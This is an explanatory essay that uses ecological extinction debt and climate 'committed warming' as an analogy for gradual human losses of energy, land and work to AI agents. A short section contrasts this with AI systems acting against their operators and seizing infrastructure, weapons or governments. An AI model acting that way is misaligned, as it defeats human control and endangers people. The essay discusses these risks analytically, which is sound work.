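# Delayed, committed losses as a model for slow harm from AI resource competition

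## Species that are doomed but not yet gone, and why the idea is applied to AI

In ecology, extinction debt is the number of species still present that a past change has committed to extinction. Ecologists use the idea to explain why a habitat can look healthy for decades or centuries after the damage that will eventually wipe out its species. The same pattern might apply to people who compete with artificial intelligence (AI) systems for energy, land, computing power and paid work, if their losses became unavoidable well before anybody could count them. This application to AI is an analogy, and nobody has shown that it holds.

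The oak woods of Killarney National Park, in south-west Ireland, show the ecological pattern on a small scale. By the late 1970s, the park's remote western woods were "ecological ghosts", with plenty of fine old trees but no young ones beneath them, The Irish Times reported in *Rhododendron* (2019). The main cause was *Rhododendron ponticum*, an ornamental evergreen shrub that reached Killarney in the 19th century and spread rapidly through the wilder woods after 1932. The grown oaks survived above the thickets, but their seedlings had too little light. *The Control of Rhododendron in Native Woodlands* (Barron, 2019) reports that about 9% of daylight reaches the ground under a canopy of oak and holly, compared with about 2% under rhododendron. *Shrub establishment favoured and grass dominance reduced in acid heath grassland systems* (Jones, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2019) describes the same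 outcome in Britain, where there are large areas of dense rhododendron and the tree canopy is ageing because nothing replaces the mature trees.

In 1979, the wood at Killarney had plenty of mature oaks but too few saplings to replace them. The shrub was not the only cause, since deer and sheep ate the oak seedlings in places it had not reached. Killarney has all the parts of an extinction debt and illustrates the mechanism, but it is not a measured case of one, because the oak as a species is not in danger from this loss.

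The forcing event is the change that causes later losses, here the spread of the shrub. The lag is the time between the forcing event and the loss, which in an oak wood can be as long as the remaining life of the trees. A realized loss has already happened and can be counted, like a dead tree or a species that surveys no longer find. A committed loss has not happened yet but will happen whichever response is chosen from a stated set.

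The last part of that definition matters because whether a loss is committed depends on which responses are available. If the only option at Killarney had been to leave the woods alone, their loss would have been committed. But in 1981 a volunteer group called Groundwork started clearing rhododendron there, soon with 100 to 200 people a year, and it eventually cleared about 350 hectares. With that response available, the loss was not committed. Groundwork stopped in 2009 after a dispute with the park's managers over methods, and rhododendron came back into woods that had been free of it for up to two decades. In April 2025 the Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported that 50 to 60 years of work had still not cleared the whole park, and that the cleared parts need regular checks for new growth.

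A forcing event need not involve an invader or look like damage. In Děvín Wood, in central Europe, oaks last regenerated in any number in the 1940s, after the final round of coppicing (regularly cutting trees back to the stump, which lets in light). The wood then became a nature reserve with restricted management, and *Tree-Rings Mirror Management Legacy* records virtually no new oaks in the decades since.

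Tilman, May and colleagues named the idea in *Habitat destruction and the extinction debt* (1994). Their model predicted extinctions generations after habitat destruction, which they called a debt, "a future ecological cost of current habitat destruction". Ecologists have since also applied the term to introduced species, but that use raises a puzzle.

### Why introduced competitors have so few known victims

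Introduced predators such as rats and cats have caused many documented extinctions, but introduced competitors, especially plants, have caused very few. Dov Sax and Steven Gaines described this contrast on islands in 2008 and asked whether an extinction debt explained it. The 2020 review *Scientists' warning on invasive alien species* also concludes that alien predators are far more likely than alien competitors to drive a native species extinct.

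Invasive species are listed as a cause of extinction for 261 of 782 animal species (a third) and 39 of 153 plant species (a quarter). These figures don't isolate the effect of alien plants, because they cover every kind of invader, including animals that eat plants, and count cases where the invader was only one of several causes. Downey and Richardson (2016), in *Alien plant invasions and native plant extinctions*, found no native plant whose extinction was entirely or directly due to alien plants. People have introduced thousands of plant species to islands, and other ecologists, whom Downey and Richardson quote, call it "somewhat of a mystery" that so few extinctions have followed.

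One explanation for the missing evidence is that the victims have not had time to disappear. In a statement quoted in Scientific American's *How Invasive Species (Slowly) Push Plants Toward Extinction*, Richardson says the main reason is that "invasions have not been around long enough". Unlike a predator, which removes adults, a competitor may only reduce the number of young, and a long-lived plant can survive for a very long time without producing any.

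Other explanations are less gloomy. An invader rarely covers the whole range of a widespread native plant, and the native can survive in refuges, places the stronger competitor does not take. If the refuges last, there is no extinction debt. Gaps in the records may also explain some of the puzzle. Seeds of some species can lie dormant in the soil for perhaps 400 years, so botanists can seldom declare that the last individual is gone, and the most sensitive species may have vanished before anyone surveyed them. Control programmes have probably saved other species.

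Gilbert and Levine (2013), in *Plant invasions and extinction debts*, carried out something like a test of the refuge explanation. They combined field measurements from a Californian landscape of patchy soils, which European grasses had invaded, with methods for calculating whether a scattered population can sustain itself. The grasses had shrunk the native plants' refuges and made it harder for seed to travel between them. Both changes greatly lowered the natives' odds of persisting, but extinction, where it was the eventual outcome, could take hundreds of years. This result is calculated from present conditions, and no one has observed such an extinction from start to finish.

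Any record without losses fits the claim that the losses are only late, so the debt explanation needs evidence that replacement is already failing. Some exists. Downey and Richardson divide the process of extinction into six thresholds. The first is crossed when deaths in a local population exceed births and new arrivals, and the last when no plants or seeds remain. They find abundant evidence that alien plants push natives over the early thresholds, but none for the final one. In North American stands of an introduced honeysuckle, three native herbs survived as well as before but produced less seed. At a New Zealand site, 24% of native plant species could no longer be found after 26 years of invasion by a climbing vine. The losses included 37% of the herbaceous species but no tall trees.

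The New Zealand result is consistent with trees taking longer to disappear, but also with tall trees tolerating the vine. Distinguishing between these explanations requires studying recruitment, the entry of new members into a population, which nobody has done for many species.

### Agents, data centres and compute

The competitor in the analogy is AI, and its most relevant form is the agent, a program built on the same kind of model as a chatbot. A chatbot answers questions, while an agent can also take actions of its own inside digital systems, such as writing and running software or making a purchase. In February 2026, Axios' *The bot population bomb* described a rapid spread of agents and quoted the investor Rohit Krishnan, who said that meaningful use of them would bring their number to a trillion "very quickly", compared with eight billion people. His estimate was a podcast remark with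 no method behind it, but a firm can in fact run as many copies of an agent as it has computers for.

This computing capacity is usually called compute. Most compute for AI comes from specialised chips. Data centres house these chips by the thousand and provide the power and cooling they need. Although an agent is software, running it takes chips, electricity and land, and often water for cooling.

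AI agents own nothing and compete with people for resources through the firms that run them, unlike a shrub, which shades a seedling directly. These firms buy the electricity, sites and chips, and have reason to buy more as long as the agents' output sells for more than it costs to produce. A household or bakery that wants the same electricity must then match the price or use less, unless somebody builds more supply. Similarly, an employer has a reason to stop hiring people for a task if an agent can do it for less than a person's wage.

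The comparison has several significant weaknesses. People can build more power stations and chip factories, but nobody can add daylight to a forest floor. The oak gets nothing from the rhododendron, whereas a farmer who sells a field to a data-centre company gets the money, and people own the company's shares and use what it makes. People can also change the rules by which firms buy and build. Ordinarily, then, the rivals for a megawatt are two groups of people, one of which is running machines. To show that people in general could lose out, one must also argue that the benefits could stop reaching most people and that most people could lose the power to do anything about it. Jan Kulveit and colleagues made an argument of this kind in their 2025 paper on gradual disempowerment.

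Humans may have refuges too. Axios noted in February 2026 that AI agents could do little in the physical world, and that marketplaces such as Rentahuman had appeared where agents could pay people to finish the offline part of a task. Physical work would be a refuge for as long as machines do not take it over. But the Californian wildflowers and grasses also have refuges, and Gilbert and Levine found that these were shrinking.

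### Slow loss and sudden takeover

Much of the writing on danger from AI concerns a sudden takeover, in which AI systems act against the wishes of the people who run them and seize control of infrastructure, weapons or governments. In ecological terms, such systems would be closer to predators than to competitors. It would be clear when the harm happened and what caused it.

In a slow loss through competition, each step would be a lawful purchase of electricity or land, or a decision not to fill a vacancy, and most steps would make sense to the people who took them. The comparison with extinction debt applies only to this slow loss, not to AI systems seizing power. Evidence that AI systems might seize power is not evidence that people are being outbid, or vice versa, and somebody could reasonably worry a lot about one and hardly at all about the other.

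The analogy joins two literatures that developed separately. Invasion ecology has field data, mostly about plants, while the literature on AI's economic and political effects consists of arguments and a few years of statistics. Findings in one are not evidence for the other, so the seed production of a herb under honeysuckle is not evidence about wages in an office. Ecology suggests a pattern to look for, in which adults persist while recruitment fails, and experience in the field shows how easily people miss it. Only evidence about human affairs can settle whether they fit the pattern. "Extinction" is also too strong a word for most of what is at issue, which is whether people keep secure access to what they need to live.

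Accurate measures can hide a delayed loss. After an alien plant arrives, the number of species at a site often goes up, as Downey and Richardson point out, because the newcomers add to the count while the natives dwindle. In Killarney, the area cleared each year rose after 2005, and spending rose to more than €200,000 in a single year, roughly ten times the annual cost of Groundwork. Meanwhile the shrub was returning to the best of the old woods. The parks service denied any reinfestation in 2014, but by 2019 two of its senior scientific staff accepted the volunteers' records without reservation, The Irish Times found. The figure for hectares cleared was accurate, but it gave little indication of whether cleared woods stayed clear. Total output, average income and the number of people in work could also be accurate and still fail to show a decline that begins with people trying to get into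 work.

The other question is whether people could reverse such a decline in time. A rhododendron seedling takes 10 to 12 years to flower, so workers have about a decade to pull up the young plants in a newly infested wood before they set seed. Barron writes that after 25 to 30 years of serious infestation, little or no native vegetation is left under the thicket. Clearing it at that stage is slow and expensive, and the wood may not return to its earlier state. A study cited by Jones and colleagues found that the forest-floor plants in one Scottish oak wood had not fully recovered 30 years after clearance. The decline is hard to detect from the old oaks, which can look much the same in the third decade as in the first.

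## How competition commits a species to extinction long before it disappears

The oaks of Killarney are slow to disappear because each tree lives so long, but short-lived species can disappear slowly too. Many of the Californian wildflowers that Gilbert and Levine studied are annuals, which grow, set seed and die within a year, yet a species may take hundreds of years to die out. When a patch of ground loses its plants, seed from a neighbouring patch can bring them back, and the species lasts as long as enough patches refill. *Habitat destruction and the extinction debt*, the 1994 paper that named the idea, is based on a model of this process.

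### The model for one species

The model divides a landscape into many equal sites, each big enough for one adult plant. The symbol p stands for the share of all sites that the species occupies, and D for the share that somebody has permanently destroyed. The colonisation rate, c, is the number of new sites that one occupied site would seed per unit of time if every site were usable and empty. The mortality rate, m, is the rate at which occupied sites lose their plant. The occupied share then changes at the rate

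dp/dt = cp(1 − D − p) − mp

The gain is cp(1 − D − p) and the loss is mp. Seed spreads in proportion to cp, lands at random, and succeeds only on the share of sites, 1 − D − p, that is neither destroyed nor already occupied. The equation also applies to whole populations on patches of ground, with m as the rate at which local populations die out.

The occupied share stops changing when gains equal losses, that is, when c(1 − D − p) = m. This gives an equilibrium of

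p = 1 − D − m/c

With no destruction, the equation is the Levins model, the root of nearly all theory about scattered populations. Amarasekare, in *Allee Effects in Metapopulation Dynamics*, points out that it behaves like the standard equation for a single population growing towards a ceiling. As long as c is greater than m, the species ends up at the same equilibrium from any starting share above zero. (Real populations can shrink too far to recover, a complication that this version leaves out.)

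Destruction lowers the equilibrium one for one, and the equilibrium reaches zero at the extinction threshold, D = 1 − m/c. This threshold equals the share of sites that the species held before any damage. In this model, a species that once grew on 60% of the land is therefore doomed when 60% of the land is destroyed, even though the remaining 40% is unchanged.

Suppose c is 0.25 and m is 0.1. A plant then holds its site for 10 units of time on average and sends out enough seed to take 2.5 sites. For the species to persist, each plant must leave at least one successor when the species is rare, so at least 1/2.5, or 40%, of the sites must remain usable, which puts the threshold at D = 0.6. If half the sites are destroyed, the species settles at 10% of the original landscape. If 62% are destroyed, each plant leaves at most 0.95 successors and the species will die out. Yet just after the destruction,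 it still grows on 60% of the remaining ground, the same density as before.

The speed of the final decline depends on how far D is beyond the threshold. Once the species is rare, its plants barely compete with each other for sites, and the occupied share shrinks at a steady rate of m − c(1 − D). At D = 0.62 that rate is 0.1 − 0.095 = 0.005 per unit of time, which gives a half-life (the natural logarithm of 2 divided by the rate) of about 139 units. The table gives other cases. Its last column assumes that the destruction hits occupied and empty sites equally, so the species starts with 60% of the remaining sites.

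| Share of sites destroyed (D) | Successors per plant when rare | Half-life of the final decline | Time until the species holds 1% of sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.25 | No extinction | Never; it settles at 10% |
| 0.62 | 0.95 | 139 | 203 |
| 0.65 | 0.88 | 55 | 126 |
| 0.90 | 0.25 | 9 | 22 |

Losses take longest just beyond the threshold because the plants there almost replace themselves. Each generation falls only 5% short of replacing itself at D = 0.62, compared with 75% at D = 0.9. The slowest declines therefore need the least repair to stop. At D = 0.62, making slightly more than 2% of the sites usable again would be enough.

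Committed losses are also hard to recognise. In a landscape with 58% of its sites destroyed, the species holds about 25% of the sites just after the damage and about 12% twenty time units later. In one with 62% destroyed, it holds about 23% and then about 10%. Both populations have more than halved, and a surveyor would have trouble telling them apart, but the first will level off at 2% and the second will vanish.

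A low mortality rate also delays extinction. Even if no seed ever succeeded again, the occupied share would take 0.69/m units of time to halve. That is about 7 units for m = 0.1, and about 139 years for an oak wood where a site loses its tree once in 200 years. Killarney's delay is of this kind.

### Which species go first

The 1994 paper used a version of the model with many species, ranked from the best competitor to the poorest. A better competitor takes over any site its seed reaches, even if a weaker species is growing there. The weaker species survive because they spread more readily and reach empty ground first. Ecologists call this a trade-off between competition and colonisation.

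Habitat destruction can benefit a weaker competitor if it colonises faster than the stronger one. In this example, the species above shares its landscape with a weaker competitor that has the same mortality but a colonisation rate of 1, four times as high. Before any destruction, the stronger species holds 60% of the sites and the weaker one 15%. With 30% of the sites destroyed, the stronger species falls to 30% and the weaker one rises to 22.5%. At 60% destruction, the stronger species is doomed and the weaker one eventually holds 30%, twice its original share. The weaker species is doomed only when destruction reaches 90%.

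The best competitors therefore go extinct first and the poorest last. In the model, the abundance of dominant species in the remaining fragments is temporary, though conservationists had often taken it as a sign that those species were safe. Each further round of destruction also causes more extinctions in a badly fragmented landscape than in a largely intact one.

Loehle, in *Habitat Destruction and the Extinction Debt Revisited*, accepts the mathematics but argues that the 1994 paper misread what D stands for. In the equation, a destroyed site's only effect is to waste the seed that lands on it. D is therefore a cut in every species' successful reproduction, and it equals the share of land destroyed only if the damage is scattered as finely as the seed. Trees among the houses and roads of a new suburb might fit, but a large remnant of forest or prairie would not. Loehle gives the example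 of a 100-by-100 grid of sites with a solid 30-by-30 block destroyed in the middle. The block covers 9% of the habitat, but only the 120 sites along its edge lose seed to it, about half of their output, so the effective D for the surviving area is 0.66%.

On this argument, the model exaggerates the debt wherever people clear land in big blocks. Loehle also thinks it understates the danger from temporary, patchy and repeated damage, such as slash-and-burn farming, fuelwood cutting or hunting. Such damage raises the mortality rate, m, but leaves habitat destruction, D, at zero. In the two-species example, adding 0.15 to the mortality rate eliminates the stronger competitor, while the weaker one can withstand an addition of 0.9. This gap is much wider than under habitat destruction, where the thresholds were 60% and 90%. Loehle therefore narrows where the model applies, but still expects the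 best competitors to die out first.

Mouquet, Matthiessen and colleagues (2011), in *Extinction Debt in Source-Sink Metacommunities*, found the opposite order by changing why the species coexist. In their model, every species spreads equally well. Each tends to have a home community, called its source, where it is the strongest, and it survives elsewhere only because migrants keep arriving. The team ran 800,000 simulations of 20 species in 20 communities, varying the amount of migration and the pattern of competitive strength. In each run, they removed four communities at random and let the rest reach a new equilibrium.

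Species died out in two waves. Those whose home community had been destroyed died out fairly quickly. Others died out later, even though their home communities remained, because the removals had upset the balance of competitive strength across the region. With three species, for example, destroying the home community of species A removes A, but it can also leave B stronger on average than C, and B then slowly drives C out. The later losses were the weaker competitors, and the strongest species sometimes became more common. According to Mouquet and colleagues, this agrees with many field studies in which good competitors benefited from fragmentation.

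The order of extinction thus depends on what allowed the species to live together. Strong competitors die out first if they spread poorly, but weak ones die out first if all species spread equally well. The delay appears in both models. Ecology therefore offers no general rule about who would lose out first in competition between people and AI systems, but it does offer a reason not to treat present numbers or dominance as proof of safety.

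### What the grasses did in California

Habitat destruction and an invading competitor have similar effects in these equations. The native can't colonize a site held by a stronger invader, just as it can't colonize a destroyed site. The invader also spreads from that site to take others. If it spreads as fast as the native, each invaded site does twice the damage of a destroyed one. The native with c = 0.25 and m = 0.1 is then doomed once the invader holds a steady 30% of the land, whereas habitat destruction would have to reach 60% to have the same effect.

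Some field plots show abrupt changes as an invader's cover grows. In studies that Downey and Richardson collected, native tree seedlings in the United States became consistently scarce where an introduced honeysuckle covered more than about 15% of the ground, and native herbs declined above 20%. In Australia, ferns declined where lantana, an introduced shrub, reached 30% cover, while trees and shrubs had no apparent threshold. These figures describe what grows on a plot, not whether a species survives in the wider landscape.

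Under the simple model, California's native grassland flowers should be in serious trouble. Seabloom and colleagues write that grasses and other annuals from the Mediterranean dominate nearly all of the state's original 9.2 million hectares of grassland, and they consider this one of the most dramatic plant invasions in the world. Many natives have disappeared from the more fertile ground. The model assumes a uniform landscape, but the natives persist mainly because the real one includes patches of soil formed from a rock called serpentine, which the invaders generally cannot take over.

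Serpentine soil is hard for any plant to grow in. The review *Plant communities in harsh sites are less invaded* explains that it is short of nitrogen, phosphorus and calcium, often contains toxic chromium and nickel, and holds little water. At the Sedgwick Reserve, in the Santa Ynez Valley near Santa Barbara, rocky serpentine outcrops called hummocks stand in a grassland with deeper soil. Native species outnumber invasive ones on the hummocks, while invasive species outnumber natives in the grassland between them.

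Live Science's *Survival Odds Grim for Native Plants Fighting Invaders* describes how Gilbert and Levine sowed several native species at this reserve, including the annual flower *Lasthenia californica*, both among introduced grasses and among a native bunchgrass. The seedlings generally did badly where the introduced grasses dominated, and no native flowers grew in one plot of wild oats.

No experiment could run long enough to show whether the species would die out. Gilbert and Levine (2010) therefore describe how to calculate whether it would in *Transforming Landscapes*, a conference report on the earlier stage of the work. Their model uses competition, seed production and seed dispersal on individual patches to calculate how often local populations die out and how often seed founds new ones. They then entered their experimental results into the model. If new populations appear too rarely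 to replace those lost, the species has an extinction debt.

Part of the damage comes from shrinking refuges. The best habitat produces up to three times as much native seed as the poorest and is also the most heavily invaded, so the natives have lost more than their loss of area suggests. Gilbert compared this to people giving up a very good diet for one that merely keeps them going. A smaller population on a poorer patch sets less seed and is more likely to die out, so the local extinction rate rises while the supply of colonists falls.

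The grasses also weaken the links between refuges. Some native plants can grow in the ground between refuges but can't sustain themselves there. These groups, called sink populations, pass on seed that helps the species spread from one refuge to the next. Gilbert and Levine estimated in 2010 that the thinning of sink populations after the invasion had reduced colonisation by up to 90% for some species.

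In the simple equation, shrinking refuges raise m and lower c, and broken links lower c further. With the values above, a 60% fall in c, from 0.25 to 0.1, would commit a species to extinction even if no sites were lost. Real plants will have other values, but a cut of up to 90% is large. *Plant invasions and extinction debts*, the full account from 2013, describes the same two routes.

The equation also helps to explain how an annual plant can take centuries to disappear. The species survives until the population on every hummock has died out, and each population can outlast many generations of flowers. If a hummock loses its population once in 300 years on average, half of the occupied hummocks would still have flowers after about 208 years without colonisation. New flowers could come up on those hummocks every spring even though the plant was founding no new populations. In Killarney, by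 contrast, the old trees hide a failure to produce young trees.

### Whether refuges last

The calculated delay of centuries before extinction depends on the refuges staying roughly as they are, and they may not. Serpentine soil keeps the grasses out because it is infertile. Pasari, Zavaleta and Weiss (2007) studied serpentine habitat in the San Francisco Bay Area, where nitrogen from car exhaust fertilises the soil, removing the disadvantage that kept the grasses out and helping them invade. They sampled plants at different distances from a highway and found that the species-poor places tended to hold a subset of the species in richer ones, which suggests that species drop out in a predictable order.

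Poor soil does not guarantee native species' safety either. *Invasion and native species loss through local extinction* reports that an introduced fountain grass in a Hawaiian dry forest invaded the most favourable habitats fastest, as the grasses did in California. But its effect on the loss of native species was significant only in habitats with fewer resources. The experiment also produced evidence of an extinction debt.

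Jane Catford and colleagues note, however, that when large numbers of species spread into new regions in prehistory, competition caused few or no extinctions, and the competing species typically coexisted. They suspect that the present could differ because so many other pressures now act at the same time, as the exhaust fumes illustrate. Even so, the fossil record makes it unsafe to assume that every refuge only delays extinction.

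People can also add refuges. In the University of Toronto's *Invading species can extinguish native plants*, Gilbert says the research could show where to create new habitat that is still too poor for the invaders but connects existing patches. These connections would increase colonisation by native plants without anyone having to clear the grasses, so the extinctions are committed only if nobody creates them or finds another remedy.

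Gilbert told Live Science that the natives do well on these patches only because the patches are "so crappy for the invasives". Similarly, the work that people keep because machines do it badly might not be the work that pays them best.

### From decades to centuries

Field studies published between 2009 and 2017 report extinction debts that had already lasted 5 to 570 years, and some projections run to 1,000 years before the last doomed species is gone. Differences in lifespan explain some of this range. *Habitat fragmentation causes immediate and time-delayed biodiversity loss at different trophic levels* compared 147 grassland remnants across Europe. The number of long-lived specialist plants in a remnant matched the past landscape better than the present one, a sign that losses were still to come. Short-lived specialist butterflies showed no such debt on a scale of about 40 years.

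Species disappeared much faster from islands in a reservoir in southern Thailand. Between 1986 and 1987 the new Chiew Larn dam flooded 165 square kilometres of forest and turned the hilltops into more than 100 islands. Biologists surveyed small mammals on 12 of them five to seven years later. The three islands of 10 to 56 hectares still had 7 to 12 species each, about as many as the nearby mainland, but the nine islands under 10 hectares had only one to three. When the biologists returned after 25 to 26 years and surveyed 16 islands, native small mammals had almost disappeared from all of them. The largest island had gone from 12 species to 5, and another from 7 to 1. Across all the islands, they detected only 13 native animals in the first year of this later survey and 9 in the second.

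From these counts the biologists estimated that an island lost half of its species in 13.9 years on average, give or take 3.9 years. (This half-life refers to the number of species, whereas the one in the table above refers to the area a single species occupies.) They projected that every island would be down to one species within 40 years. The mainland forest around the reservoir showed no similar decline, so the islands' isolation evidently mattered.

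Isolation was probably not the only cause. The Malayan field rat, which does not naturally live in undisturbed forest in the region, had come to dominate every island by the later survey, and the biologists think it was partly responsible for the collapse. They had no rat-free islands for comparison, so they could not work out how many species would have died out from isolation alone, or how much longer that would have taken. Still, the case shows that committed extinctions can happen within a single human generation when populations are small and an invader arrives on top of the habitat loss.

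Unusually, the larger Thai islands lost species faster than the small ones, partly because they had more to lose. Another team of ecologists pooled 385 observations from 43 studies of mammals, birds, reptiles, invertebrates and plants, and found that the half-life of an extinction debt grows with the area of the remnant in all five groups. The half-life depends roughly on how many individuals each species had for the area that was left. It grew with about the square root of that number, so four times as many individuals roughly doubled it, except among invertebrates, where the effect was weaker. The team measured half-lives in generations, so with equal numbers of individuals per species, trees with a generation of 30 years would keep their debt ten times as long as herbs with a generation of three.

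Many earlier studies had assumed exponential decay, in which each halving of the debt takes the same time. The pooled data from the same analysis fit a power law better, which means that species disappear quickly at first and then more and more slowly, possibly because the survivors have more room once some of their competitors are gone. Few researchers have followed a single habitat from start to finish, however, so the evidence comes mostly from comparing different places at different stages. The team's model also assumes that habitat loss is sudden and permanent and that nothing lives between the remnants, which is not true of the Californian hummocks.

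If the power law is right, the first loss can come early even when the half-life is long. The team calculated that an isolated 10-square-kilometre remnant would lose its first tropical bird species in less than 10 years, but would take 351 years to lose half of the species it would eventually lose. Even a 1,000-square-kilometre remnant would lose its first bird species after about 32 years.

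## What it means for a future loss to be committed

The estimate that an isolated remnant takes 351 years to lose half of its doomed tropical birds assumes that the remnant stays isolated. If people planted forest between it and its neighbours, some of those birds might survive. As at Killarney, whether the loss is committed depends on which responses are available. More exactly, a loss is committed relative to a stated set of responses if it happens by a stated date under every response in the set.

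The definition also gives the loss a size. Each response leads to some amount of loss, and the committed loss is the smallest of these amounts:

committed loss = minimum of L(r) over all responses r in the set R

L(r) is the loss by the chosen date if people take response r. Any loss above the minimum depends on choices that people have not yet made. Adding a response to the set can lower the committed loss or leave it unchanged, but can never raise it, so two people who disagree about whether a loss is committed may simply have different sets in mind. As time passes and options expire, the set shrinks and the committed loss can grow, even in years when nothing visible happens. (An invention can reverse this by adding a response that nobody had before.)

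The model species lost 62% of its sites, slightly more than the 60% it could withstand, so it dies out if nothing further changes. If landowners are likely to agree to a policy that restores 1% of the sites, destruction falls to 61%, which is still too much, and the species still dies out. But the half-life of its decline doubles, from about 139 to about 277 units of time, and anybody monitoring the species would probably call the policy a success. If people may do anything physically possible, they can restore every site, and the species eventually occupies 60% of them again, as it did originally. Its extinction is therefore committed if nothing changes and under the likely policy, but not relative to everything people could do.

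### Warming at constant concentrations and after emissions stop

Climate science has the best-studied example of this problem. The *Glossary* of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, defines a climate change commitment as future change that is unavoidable because of inertia in the physical climate and in society. It lists three types, depending on whether people hold the composition of the atmosphere constant, hold yearly emissions constant, or cut emissions to zero from now on. "Nothing further changes" could describe either of the first two, which differ because constant emissions keep adding to the gases in the air.

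For years many people confused constant composition with zero emissions. Matthews (2023), in *How much additional global warming should we expect from past CO2 emissions?*, traces the mistake to the way climate models developed. Early models took the amount of carbon dioxide (CO2) in the air as an input instead of calculating it from emissions. The IPCC's 2007 report included experiments in which modellers held the atmosphere at its 2000 composition. The simulated world warmed by about another 0.5°C over 100 years, because oceans take a long time to heat up. Scientists and journalists widely described this as warming that would happen however fast people cut emissions.

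The land and oceans absorb more than half of the CO2 people emit each year. People would have to keep emitting enough to replace this uptake to hold the atmospheric concentration constant, and if they stopped emitting, it would fall. In later models that included this uptake, two delayed effects roughly cancel out. The oceans are still warming in response to past emissions, but the falling concentration reduces the heat that the air traps. The best estimate of further warming after CO2 emissions stop is therefore close to zero, although it could be somewhat above or below.

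The older reading has persisted. Hausfather (2021), in *Will global warming 'stop' as soon as net-zero emissions are reached?*, complained that media reports frequently described future warming as "locked in" whatever society chose. On 13 November 2023, a day before Matthews published his correction, Owen (2023), in *Climate tipping points could be triggered by 'committed warming'*, reported on a study that used the constant-concentration meaning. The study's diagram clearly separated the two meanings, but readers could not tell from the headline which one was meant.

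Stopping all emissions would warm the planet more at first than stopping CO2 emissions alone, because burning fuel also releases fine particles that cool the planet and drop out of the air within days or weeks, while much of the CO2 stays for centuries. Climate modellers estimated that if all human emissions had ended at the start of 2021, the world would have warmed by about another 0.2°C and stayed above its 2020 temperature for some 18 years, before cooling to below that level by 2100. If only CO2 emissions had ended and everything else had stayed the same, the temperature would have remained within about 0.1°C of where it was. The most drastic response therefore doesn't give the lowest peak temperature, so a set of responses called "anything physically possible" has to include ending some emissions while continuing others, as well as the extremes.

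The same modellers found that, on a path of medium emissions, there was a two-in-three chance that by 2029 the world would be committed to passing 1.5°C at least temporarily, even if all emissions then stopped at once. There was the same chance that it would actually pass 1.5°C by 2035. But the world would not be committed until 2055 to still being above 1.5°C in 2100. A temporary loss can thus become committed before anybody can measure it, while a lasting loss of the same size can still be avoided long after the temporary one has arrived.

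*Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, 2026) reports that human-caused warming reached 1.37°C in 2025 and is increasing by 0.27°C per decade. The IGCC project, which produces these indicators, estimates that from the start of 2026 people could emit another 130 billion tonnes of CO2 before committing the world to 1.5°C of warming. That is about three years of emissions at the current rate.

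In September 2026 the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) declared that exceeding 1.5°C was now unavoidable. According to Anderson (2026), in *World Has No Realistic Path to Meet 1.5ºC Warming Target, UN Declares*, UNEP's report also identified one path that stays within the carbon budget, in which global CO2 emissions fall steadily from 2025 to zero by 2031. A straight-line fall from 40 billion tonnes a year to zero over six years adds up to about 120 billion tonnes. UNEP rules this path out as infeasible, not as physically impossible, and has elsewhere answered "Technically, yes" to the question of whether the world could stay below 1.5°C. "Unavoidable" here therefore means committed relative to a set of feasible responses.

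The peak that UNEP considers committed is well below the warming the world is heading for. The lowest peak it still thinks possible is 1.7–1.8°C, around mid-century, as Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports. Limiting warming to that peak would require cutting emissions by 45% between 2025 and 2035, whereas countries' present pledges would cut them by 11–15%. UNEP projects 2.8°C of warming by 2100 under current policies and 2.6°C if countries keep their pledges, according to Deccan Chronicle's *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C Warming Despite Climate Pledges* (2026). Roughly a degree of the 2.8°C could therefore still be avoided, given what UNEP considers feasible.

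Matthews attributes much of the unavoidable part to inertia in society. Power stations and other equipment that burn fossil fuels will keep emitting unless their owners retire them early. Several studies have found that these emissions alone would warm the world to the most ambitious Paris target or beyond. Any committed loss from AI would be mostly of this social kind, because nothing in physics stops people from changing who gets electricity or income. This makes the loss harder to estimate, since no physical law determines which responses belong in the set.

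Calling a loss committed, without saying relative to what, may also lead people to stop looking for responses that would still reduce it. In *UNEP climate overshoot report 'risks being call to apathy, not to arms'* (2026), the research institute Climate Analytics raised a similar concern about UNEP's September report, complaining that it hardly mentioned phasing out fossil fuels. Bill Hare, who heads the institute, said the report did a poor job of showing a way out.

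### Forecasts, irreversible losses and tipping points

A forecast loss is one that somebody expects, given what people will probably do. A committed loss has to follow from every response in the set, including the unlikely ones. The World Meteorological Organization puts the chance that average warming in 2026–2030 will exceed 1.5°C at three in four, which is a forecast because it doesn't depend on what people could do if they tried harder. Climate Change Tracker's *Progress of Global Climate Change 2025* mixes the two ideas when it calls 1.5°C of long-term warming "inevitable in around four years if we don't take" immediate action. The "if" makes this a forecast for one course of action. The IPCC calls such a result a projection, because it depends on assumptions about the future that may turn out to be wrong.

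An irreversible loss is one that nobody can undo once it has happened, though it may still be preventable. Matthews and Solomon made this distinction in the title of a 2013 article, *Irreversible does not mean unavoidable*. The extinction of a plant that still has healthy populations would be irreversible, but it isn't committed because it can still be prevented. Conversely, UNEP considers passing 1.5°C unavoidable but thinks that temperatures could come back down by 2100. Even then, Anderson reports, seas would continue to rise and extinct species would not return.

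A tipping point is a limit beyond which a system starts to behave in a qualitatively different way. It is a property of the system, whereas whether a loss is committed also depends on what people can do about that loss. The oceans' slow warming under a constant atmosphere is a committed change with no tipping point. In the model of scattered plants, the extinction threshold works like a tipping point, but the species can cross it and survive if people restore enough sites soon enough. A tipping point and a committed loss can also coincide. UNEP's report warns that parts of the West Antarctic ice sheet may already have passed thresholds for irreversible ice loss.

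The point of no return is the last date on which some response in the set would still prevent the loss. The narrower the set, the earlier this date comes. For warming past 1.5°C, the date has already gone by if the set includes only the responses UNEP considers feasible, but possibly not if it also includes stopping all CO2 emissions tomorrow. Common Dreams reports that UNEP nevertheless insisted the inevitable rise was not a point of no return. UNEP was referring to a different loss, a permanent rise above 1.5°C, which people can still prevent.

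### A tree, a pensioner and a state

Suppose an oak stands in a thicket so dark that none of its seedlings survive. The failure to replace the oak counts as an extinction debt because it would not have happened without the thicket. The oak's own death does not count, since it would also die eventually in a healthy wood. An extinction debt thus needs a comparison with what would have happened without the forcing event, as well as a date. The loss of the wood is committed only if nobody clears the thicket. Even if the oak were sterile, people could plant acorns from another one, and if it were the last tree of its species, they might still be able to grow cuttings from it. Whether the loss is committed therefore also depends on whether the thing at stake is this tree, this wood or the whole species.

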